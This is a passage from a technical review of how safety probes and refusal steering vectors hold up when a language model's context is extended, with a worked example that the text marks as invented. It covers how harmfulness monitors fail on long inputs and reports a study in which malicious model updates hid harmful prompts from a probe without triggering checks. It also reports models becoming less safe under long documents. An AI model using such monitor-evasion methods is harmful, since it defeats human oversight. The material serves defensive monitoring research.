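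For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 on average and all other tokens score 0, the mean score is 0.5 over a 1,000-token prompt and about 0.0006 over a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but its weights also sum to 1, so it can suffer from the same dilution. The two designs that closed most of the gap take a maximum over parts of the input. One computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. The other came from a search of about 2,500 probe designs by AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best.

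The AlphaEvolve probe had a test error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long inputs. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states of inputs with up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory and had to be moved in and out of it.

The difference in test error is small partly because of how Kramár and colleagues weight mistakes. The paper gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the share of missed attacks a weight of 5, so a gap of a few points in missed attacks on one test set barely changes the total. The AlphaEvolve probe missed 4.76% of long attacks, against 1.34% for the probe trained on long inputs. The published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5, but the two probes would still be close with a weight of 5, at about 4.2% and 3.9% error.

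The linear results call for caution. On 12 public datasets, the paper's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. They also tested long inputs on a single model that already had a long context window, so their results show what happens when inputs get longer but not how Gemini's directions changed during any extension.

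### Why a maximum causes more false alarms

Scoring an input by its maximum token score has the opposite problem from using the mean. Longer benign inputs are more likely to exceed the threshold, even if the direction and the distribution of token scores stay the same, because each extra token is another chance to exceed it.

Suppose that benign token scores are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 flags 1% of inputs with 100 tokens. For an input with n tokens, the false-positive rate is

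1 − 0.99^(n/100)

| Tokens in the input | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

Neighbouring tokens in real text have correlated scores, so the rate would rise more slowly. Still, the 20-head probe in the table above flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of long ones.

To bring the false-positive rate at 100,000 tokens back to 1%, the team would have to raise the threshold to 5.20. If a harmful request contains a single revealing token whose score averages 5, the probe would then detect it 42% of the time, down from 90% at the old threshold. Averaging scores over 10 tokens before taking the maximum avoids most of this loss when the harmful passage is at least 10 tokens long. Such a passage still averages 5, but with independent noise the standard deviation of a 10-token average is only 0.32, so a threshold of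 about 1.6 is high enough.

A team that sees many false alarms on long inputs should plot the scores of individual tokens before concluding that the direction has moved. If the scores have the same distribution in short and long inputs, pooling is causing the false alarms. The next section covers how to reset the threshold.

### When the context changes the content

Pooling can't explain every failure. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can reverse how a model represents the answers to some questions. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated parts of the study with the 12B and 4B versions and with Qwen3 14B.

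They wrote yes/no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. On generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, they fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers. Their measure is the margin

Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

summed over the questions q, where φ is the probe's score before the logistic function, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the non-factual answers higher.

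In the simplest test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day", and two reversed answers followed. After these three exchanges, the margin was negative even for generic questions. The probe may have been tracking the expected answer rather than the true one, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a direction that worked in both settings.

With this improved probe, they replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

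| Questions | Correct, no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues conclude from several controls that the model adapts to the role it is playing. The reversal also occurred when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, and it appeared in all the later layers where the probe worked. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, its representations switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

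The 12B model showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B model changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so it could not be used for the main test. The study covers only a few conversations. The correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is also open to dispute, which makes the consciousness result more ambiguous than the chakras result.

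The truth direction still seems to have worked in these conversations, since it sorted generic statements correctly, but the answers about the topic had moved to the other side of it. This reversal appeared after three exchanges, so it does not require a long input or an extended model. In the filler experiment, a team can distinguish such a reversal from a failure of the direction itself by testing both unrelated statements and statements about the filler's topic. If only the statements about the topic fail, the content of the filler is the likely cause.

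The effect of steering can also change. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a direction taken from the token before the answer. Without a conversation, this pushed answers towards "yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention pushed answers on that topic towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as before. Steering that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

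### Steering at long lengths

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) comes closest to directly testing how steering varies with input length. It steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to put its answers in double quotation marks while the model retrieves facts from inputs of 1K to 16K tokens, all far below the model's 128K limit. Ordinary steering vectors enforced the format on inputs of up to 2K. At 16K, compliance with one method, DISCO-Q, had fallen by more than half. Retrieval accuracy under ordinary steering dropped sharply beyond 4K. The paper's own method, which limits how much steering disturbs attention, held up better. Quotation marks are a simple target, though, and truth or persona vectors could behave differently.

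Refusal steering may depend less on input length. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores while steering models towards or away from refusal, and performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families. The vector works mainly by changing the values that heads pass on, and hardly by changing where they attend. Adding the same vector at every position changes every value by roughly the same amount. Because attention weights sum to 1, the full change reaches the head's output however much filler there is. A vector added at only a few tokens should have less effect as more attention goes to other tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction at 100K tokens.

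In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test at about 1,000 tokens. They compare vectors that act on every token with those that act on only a few prompt tokens. They score each answer from 0 to 2, combining the presence of the concept with the answer's relevance and fluency.

| Model | All tokens | A few prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.36 |
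| Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.75 | 1.04 |

The two Gemma models fit the prediction. On Qwen, the prompt-only vectors did better because steering every token damaged the quality of the text. But the 1,000-token prompts were also mathematics problems, unlike the general instructions in the training data, so length was not the only difference. A change of task alone can weaken a vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports large losses when 36 vectors extracted from style prompts were used for summaries and emails. A test of length should therefore keep the question the same and change only the filler.

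The length of a prompt also affects the steering vector extracted from it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the vector's norm increases sharply when the prompt includes one worked example, then grows slowly as more are added. When these vectors were scaled to the norm of the vector from a prompt with no examples, they steered less strongly than that vector did. This is another reason to scale vectors to the same norm before comparing their effects.

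Long answers are a separate problem, especially for personas. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, argue that a fixed vector becomes misaligned as the hidden state drifts during generation. In one test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a direction computed from the current state's nearest examples beat a fixed vector of the same strength for two traits, but not for a third. This supports the idea that the best direction depends on the state, but the test used multiple-choice questions, so it did not measure drift over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) found no fading over answers of up to 6,144 tokens on 120 mathematics questions. That result may not apply to a fixed vector added at every token, because VERS edits the hidden states only at paragraph breaks and works from explanations of the model's activations.

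### Refusals in long contexts

Models often become less safe when a harmful instruction comes with a long document. *LongSafety* tests 16 models on 1,543 such cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions when given them alone, but to only 13.4% when the documents were included. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest drop, from 89.9% to 77.7%.

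Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A long case counts as safe only if the model responds safely both when the instruction comes before the document and when it comes after, while a short case requires only one safe response. If the two responses were independent and the document had no effect, Llama's rate would fall from 74.2% to 55%. The remaining drop, from 55% to 13.4%, is large.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues also varied the length of the document in 200 of the cases. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document got longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed sharply with the first 500 words but little after that, which suggests that related content affects them more than length does. The average document would fit in Llama 3's original 8K window with little or no room to spare. A team could therefore run many of these cases on both the original and the extended model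 to see whether extension made the problem worse.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that refusal rates can rise or fall when prompts get longer. They added up to 200K tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that operate tools. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half the original rate according to its results section.

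The models also got worse at the tasks themselves. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and note that the companies providing access to the models may have added their own filters. Refusals that happen because a model has lost track of the task are not evidence that it has become more sensitive to harm.

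Refusal rates can't establish that a direction moved, which is clearest when the filler comes after the request. In a standard transformer with fixed rotary settings, text after the request doesn't change the request's hidden states. A harmfulness probe that reads the last token of the request would therefore give the same score with no filler as with 200K tokens of it, even if the refusal rate rose from 5% to 40%. The change must have occurred later, while the model read the filler or began its answer.

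To test whether the refusal direction has changed, a team has to measure it at the end of the chat template with short and long inputs, then steer with both resulting vectors at 100K tokens. If the old vector makes the extended model refuse harmless long prompts as reliably as harmless short ones, that vector still works, and the change in refusals on harmful prompts must have another cause.

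## Deciding whether to reuse, realign or re-estimate a direction

Once a team knows how a direction has changed, it can look for the cheapest repair that fixes that change.

| Change | Repair for a probe | Repair for a steering vector | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | New threshold | Usually none | Stored negative examples |
| Gain g | New threshold, though lost separation stays lost | New strength, α₁ = gα₀ | Labelled examples, or a steering sweep |
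| Rotation | Linear map or fresh extraction | Linear map or fresh extraction | Unlabelled prompts run through both models, or labelled examples |
| Concept relearned | Fresh extraction | Fresh extraction | Labelled examples |

A concept is *relearned* when training changes what separates its positive and negative examples, as instruction tuning does for refusal. In that case, mapping coordinates between the models before and after training can't fully correct the original direction.

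### New thresholds

To reset a threshold, the team scores its stored negative examples on the extended model with the frozen probe, then sets the threshold so that the share of examples scoring at or above it equals the target false-positive rate. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 benign prompts in nine tests, eight of them on updates from a base model to its chat version. The false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh benign prompts in place of the stored ones, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

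Setting a new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% in another, down from 71%. In the other seven tests, the detection rate stayed about the same or rose.

The stored prompts have to resemble the prompts the probe will be used on. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but on the same model it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another.

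The prompts used to reset the threshold also have to be free of harmful ones. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts, because ten prompts are 1% of the set, enough to push a 1% threshold above every benign score.

Using live traffic instead of stored prompts to set the new threshold is risky. One method finds the old threshold's rank among the scores in one sample of recent traffic and sets the new threshold at the same rank in a second sample. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection dropped to 21–32%. A longer context window may itself attract different traffic.

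### Restandardisation

If the probe standardises its inputs, the team can recompute the means and standard deviations on the extended model and keep everything else. For coordinate i of the hidden state,

zᵢ = (hᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ becomes zᵢ′ = (hᵢ − mᵢ′)/sᵢ′

where mᵢ′ and sᵢ′ come from the extended model. This corrects offsets and changes of spread in each coordinate, but not rotations.

The reference prompts need the same mix of classes as the probe's training data. With the class-balanced training prompts as the reference, Shire and Kim got false-positive rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With traffic that was 1% harmful as the reference, the rates were 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of nine tests, this was worse than no repair.

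In the earlier threshold example, benign prompts score 0 on average, harmful prompts score 3 on average, and the threshold is 2.33. The average score in a balanced training set is therefore 1.5. If the team recomputes the means on benign prompts alone, the benign average rises to 1.5 and 20% of benign prompts exceed the threshold.

### Linear maps for probes and steering vectors

Realignment needs the same prompts run through both models as identical tokens, but no labels. Let x₀ and x₁ be a prompt's hidden states in the original and extended models after subtracting each model's average, m₀ or m₁. The map M carries an extended state back into the original coordinates:

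ĥ = m₀ + M(h₁ − m₁)

The old probe then scores ĥ. To fit M, the team sums two products over all prompts, C₁₁ = Σ x₁x₁ᵀ and C₀₁ = Σ x₀x₁ᵀ.

*Ridge regression* minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on large entries of M, which gives

M = C₀₁(C₁₁ + λI)⁻¹

*Orthogonal Procrustes* allows only rotations and reflections. From the singular value decomposition C₀₁ = USVᵀ, it takes

M = UVᵀ

Ridge can also stretch and shrink the space, so it can correct a gain, which Procrustes can't. But ridge can also go wrong in more ways. In 4,096 dimensions, M has nearly 17 million entries, and 1,000 prompts provide no data on most directions. Ridge maps any component along those unseen directions to zero. Shire and Kim chose the Procrustes map closest to the identity, which leaves such components roughly as they were. The prompts should therefore vary along the concept of interest, even if they are unlabeled.

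The team can fold the map into a probe's weights. Since w·M(h₁ − m₁) = (Mᵀw)·(h₁ − m₁), the new weights are Mᵀw, and the probe takes no more compute to run than before.

A steering vector has to travel the other way, from the original model to the extended one. It is a difference between states, so the averages drop out. With Procrustes,

v₁ = Mᵀv₀

Suppose extension rotated a two-dimensional space by 30 degrees anticlockwise. The old vector (1, 0) should become (0.87, 0.5), which is what Mᵀv₀ gives. If the team applied M by mistake, it would get (0.87, −0.5), which is 60 degrees from the correct direction.

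The transpose of a map fitted with ridge regression is not its inverse, so the team should fit a second map with the two models' roles swapped, N = C₁₀(C₀₀ + λI)⁻¹, and use v₁ = Nv₀. The ridge penalty tends to shorten v₁, so the team should rescale it and search again for a good α.

### Why realignment worked in one study and failed in another

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, fine-tune, layer and subsample. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and a label-free map repaired it in all the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70.

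| Monitor | Repaired, of 54 | AUROC before the update | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | – | – |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | – | – |

The success rule is lenient, because a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.60 would count as repaired at 0.71. The AUROC figures are more persuasive, because recovery was almost complete for the two monitors that needed the most repairs. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and used it for all four monitors.

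Shire and Kim tested whether a realigned probe that kept its old threshold stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its target false-positive rate. They used nine cases in each of three groups: mostly base-to-chat updates, mostly chat-model updates, and their own LoRA fine-tunes. Ridge realignment fell outside this range in all 27 cases. Procrustes realignment fell outside it in six cases in the base-to-chat group, four in the chat-model group and three in the LoRA group.

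The two results are compatible because Duan measured how well the scores rank prompts, while Shire and Kim measured performance at a fixed threshold. Suppose a ridge map moves every score 20% closer to the benign average. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a threshold that 1% of benign prompts used to exceed now lies 2.91 standard deviations above their average instead of 2.33, so only 0.18% exceed it.

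Shrinkage of this kind is a plausible cause of the ridge failures, particularly because Shire and Kim fitted these maps on benign prompts alone. But this has not been established, because a prediction they registered about the amount of shrinkage failed. Their study also provides little evidence about whether realignment can repair a ranking, because their frozen probes still ranked prompts well without it.

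Some evidence suggests that realignment is less reliable than Duan's uniformly successful results imply. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission that followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but it sometimes plateaued below the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one. After any realignment, a team should therefore check the AUROC on labelled examples and then reset the threshold.

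### Maps between unrelated models

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map, fitted by ordinary least squares, to carry steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. If a map works between separately trained models, it should be easier to find one between a model and its context-extended version.

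The mapped vectors worked about as well as a model's own. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, Llama 2 gave the refusing option a probability of 74% without steering, 89% with its own vector, and 88–89% with vectors mapped from the other two models.

This comparison of mapped and native vectors is a weaker test than it looks, because Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that define the concept. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can match every pair of states exactly. The map would then also turn the source model's average difference between the contrasting texts' states into the target's, making the mapped vector identical to the native one by construction. Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept's texts works for other concepts, which is better evidence.

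Steering with native vectors did not increase refusal in open-ended answers in any of the three models, as judged by a grader. The mapped vectors' scores on that test are therefore not very informative.

For context extension, the map used to realign a direction should be fitted on neutral text. A team that can run the concept's own contrasting examples through the extended model can compute the new direction directly from them and doesn't need a map.

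### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose k anchor prompts, a₁ to aₖ, and describe each input by its angles to them:

r(x) = [∠(h(x), h(a₁)), …, ∠(h(x), h(aₖ))]

They train a probe on these k numbers in one model and apply it unchanged in another. The *global* version joins the hidden states of several layers into one long vector h, while the *local* version takes h from a single layer.

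They tested this on the refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 mentioned earlier, using probes that detect unsafe prompts. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, for four of the eight updates.

| Model and update | Standard probe | Local, old anchors | Global, old anchors | Global, anchors re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 | −6.5 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −7.1 | −3.3 | −5.8 |
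| 7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −5.8 | −7.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The global probes lost much less than the standard ones. Re-running the anchors through the updated model did not reliably help, so the updates probably did not rotate the whole space. Such a rotation would have preserved the angles between states in the updated model but changed their angles to the old anchor states, making it essential to re-run the anchors.

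The advantage may come more from combining layers than from the anchors, since the local probes lost more than the standard ones on the 7B model. A standard probe on the same six layers joined would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The method doesn't make an existing direction usable either. The team would have to train an anchored probe on the original model, and a list of angles can't serve as a steering vector. Some transfers between unrelated models also fail. Transferred probes for whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

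### When to extract a new direction

Re-estimating a direction often takes no more compute than realigning it. If the team still has the labelled prompts used to compute a difference in means, it can re-estimate the direction by running them through the extended model once, while fitting a map for realignment requires a pass over some other set of prompts. Realignment makes more sense when the labelled examples are private or missing, when the direction is a persona vector that depends on graded answers, or when the team can use one map to realign dozens of directions.

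A newly estimated direction can be less accurate than the old one. In the earlier noise example, a difference in means from 100 examples per class typically lies 35 degrees from the true direction. An old direction estimated from 5,000 examples per class lies about 6 degrees from the true direction before extension. If extension has rotated the true direction by 10 degrees, the old estimate is still only about 12 degrees off, so replacing it with the noisier new one would be a mistake.

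Refitting a probe can also make very little difference. When Shire and Kim refitted theirs after each update, the AUROC changed by a median of 0.002 across 16 updates and fine-tunes.

### Reuse or revalidate

Tsatsos makes the strongest case for reuse. Fitting a new probe for every release requires collecting labelled prompts and extracting hidden states, but his old probes kept their accuracy without refitting. Their AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across two test sets and eight successor models. He recommends measuring transfer directly rather than inferring it from the angle between directions. Bakker and Louizos also favour reuse, but for anchored probes.

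By contrast, Duan argues that fine-tuning should trigger revalidation by default, and Shire and Kim would re-measure the false-positive rate after every update. Das and Fioretto go further and advise retraining.

Much of this disagreement arises because the papers discuss different parts of the probe, its weights and its threshold. Tsatsos defends reusing the weights but says that thresholds need recalibration on each new dataset. Shire and Kim also keep the weights and change only the threshold. The remaining dispute is whether a team without labelled data can trust the old weights to rank examples correctly. The large drops in AUROC that Duan reports suggest that it can't, and Tsatsos's results don't rule out such drops. For one distilled model, his interval for the change in AUROC extends down to −0.045, close to Duan's cut-off of −0.05, and he notes that his intervals are too narrow.

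Checking the direction after every context extension seems better than skipping the check. Running a few thousand short prompts takes very little compute compared with the extension itself, and there is still no direct evidence that directions survive it. If the direction passes, reuse is the sensible default, because estimating a new one introduces its own error.

A team with many probes can decide which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing. Checking 30% of the probes, selected using the model, caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than selecting them with simpler rankings. None of the updates in the model's training data changed the rotary settings, so its predictions for context extension are untested.

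Teams that download an extended model from a third party have another reason to keep labelled examples. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates that hid one category of harmful prompts from a probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 points without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on benign scores. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three of these attempts, although they designed the test after scoring the attacks.

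### An invented example

The model, the criteria and all the results below are invented. A team has a truth probe and a refusal vector for an 8K chat model. The probe passes statements it classifies as true, with a threshold that lets through 5% of false statements. The team adds the refusal vector whenever a separate filter flags a request. The developer then releases a 128K version of the model. According to its model card, the extension training included some chat data at the end.

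The team sets its pass criteria before it runs anything:

| Test | Truth probe | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, short inputs | AUROC within 0.01 of the original and 0.02 of a new native probe; 3.3–7.5% of false statements pass | – |
| Steering sweep, short inputs | – | At some strength, at least 90% of requests refused and at most 5% of answers incoherent |
| Inputs of 100K tokens | d′ at least 80% of its short-input value; 3.3–7.5% of false statements pass | At the chosen strength, at least 85% refused and at most 5% incoherent |

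The team sets no minimum for cosine similarity, because it doesn't establish whether a direction works. If a direction fails a test, the team will first try a new threshold or strength, then realign the direction with a map, then re-estimate it. Each repair has to pass the same test.

On short inputs, after correction for noise, the truth directions in the two models have a cosine of 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99), and the refusal directions have a cosine of 0.71 (interval 0.63 to 0.79). The refusal direction has turned by about 45 degrees, so the team prepares a map and a native vector before the steering test.

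For the truth probe, the team scores 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements that it did not use for fitting. It resets thresholds on a separate set of false statements.

| Condition | AUROC | False statements that pass | True statements that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.990 | 5.0% | 95% |
| Extended model, old threshold | 0.988 | 14.8% | 98% |
| Extended model, new threshold | 0.988 | 5.0% | 94% |
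| Same threshold, after 100K tokens of filler | 0.980 | 12.6% | 96% |
| Long-input threshold, after 100K tokens of filler | 0.980 | 5.0% | 90% |

A new native probe has an AUROC of 0.990, so the old ranking is still acceptable. Every score has risen by about 0.6 standard deviations, which makes the old threshold wrong, but setting a new threshold corrects this.

After 100K tokens of filler, d′ is 2.9, or 91% of its short-input value of 3.2. The direction passes again, but the scores have risen by another half standard deviation and the new threshold fails. The team keeps the old truth direction and uses a second threshold for long inputs. It measures the scores at 8K, 32K and 64K tokens to decide at what length to switch thresholds.

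The team adds each refusal vector to the extended model while it answers 200 harmless requests, and counts the refusals. The vectors all have the same length before they are multiplied by α. The mapped vector is the old one transformed by a Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 unlabelled prompts.

| Strength α | Old vector | Mapped vector | Native vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 30% | 68% | 2% |
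| 1.5 | 43% | 58% | 94% | 2% |
| 2 | 61% | 74% | 97% | 3% |
| 3 | 70% | 81% | 98% | 5% |

At strengths up to 2, fewer than 5% of the answers are incoherent, whichever vector is used. At strength 3, 22% are incoherent with the old vector and 18% with the mapped one.

The old vector fails at every strength, so a change of gain can't fully explain the failure. Its cosine with the native direction is 0.71, so at α = 2 its component along that direction equals a native vector at α of about 1.4. That component alone should produce roughly 90% refusals, but the model refuses only 61% of the requests, so the rest of the old vector seems to interfere.

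The map helps but also falls short of 90%. It captures the general shift in hidden states, but the chat data probably changed refusal itself. The native vector reaches 90% at α = 1.5, with 1% of answers incoherent.

With 100K tokens of filler before each request and the native vector applied at the same strength, the model still refuses 91% of requests, compared with 8% without steering, and 2% of its answers are incoherent. The team replaces the old refusal vector with the native one, using α = 1.5 for inputs of any length.
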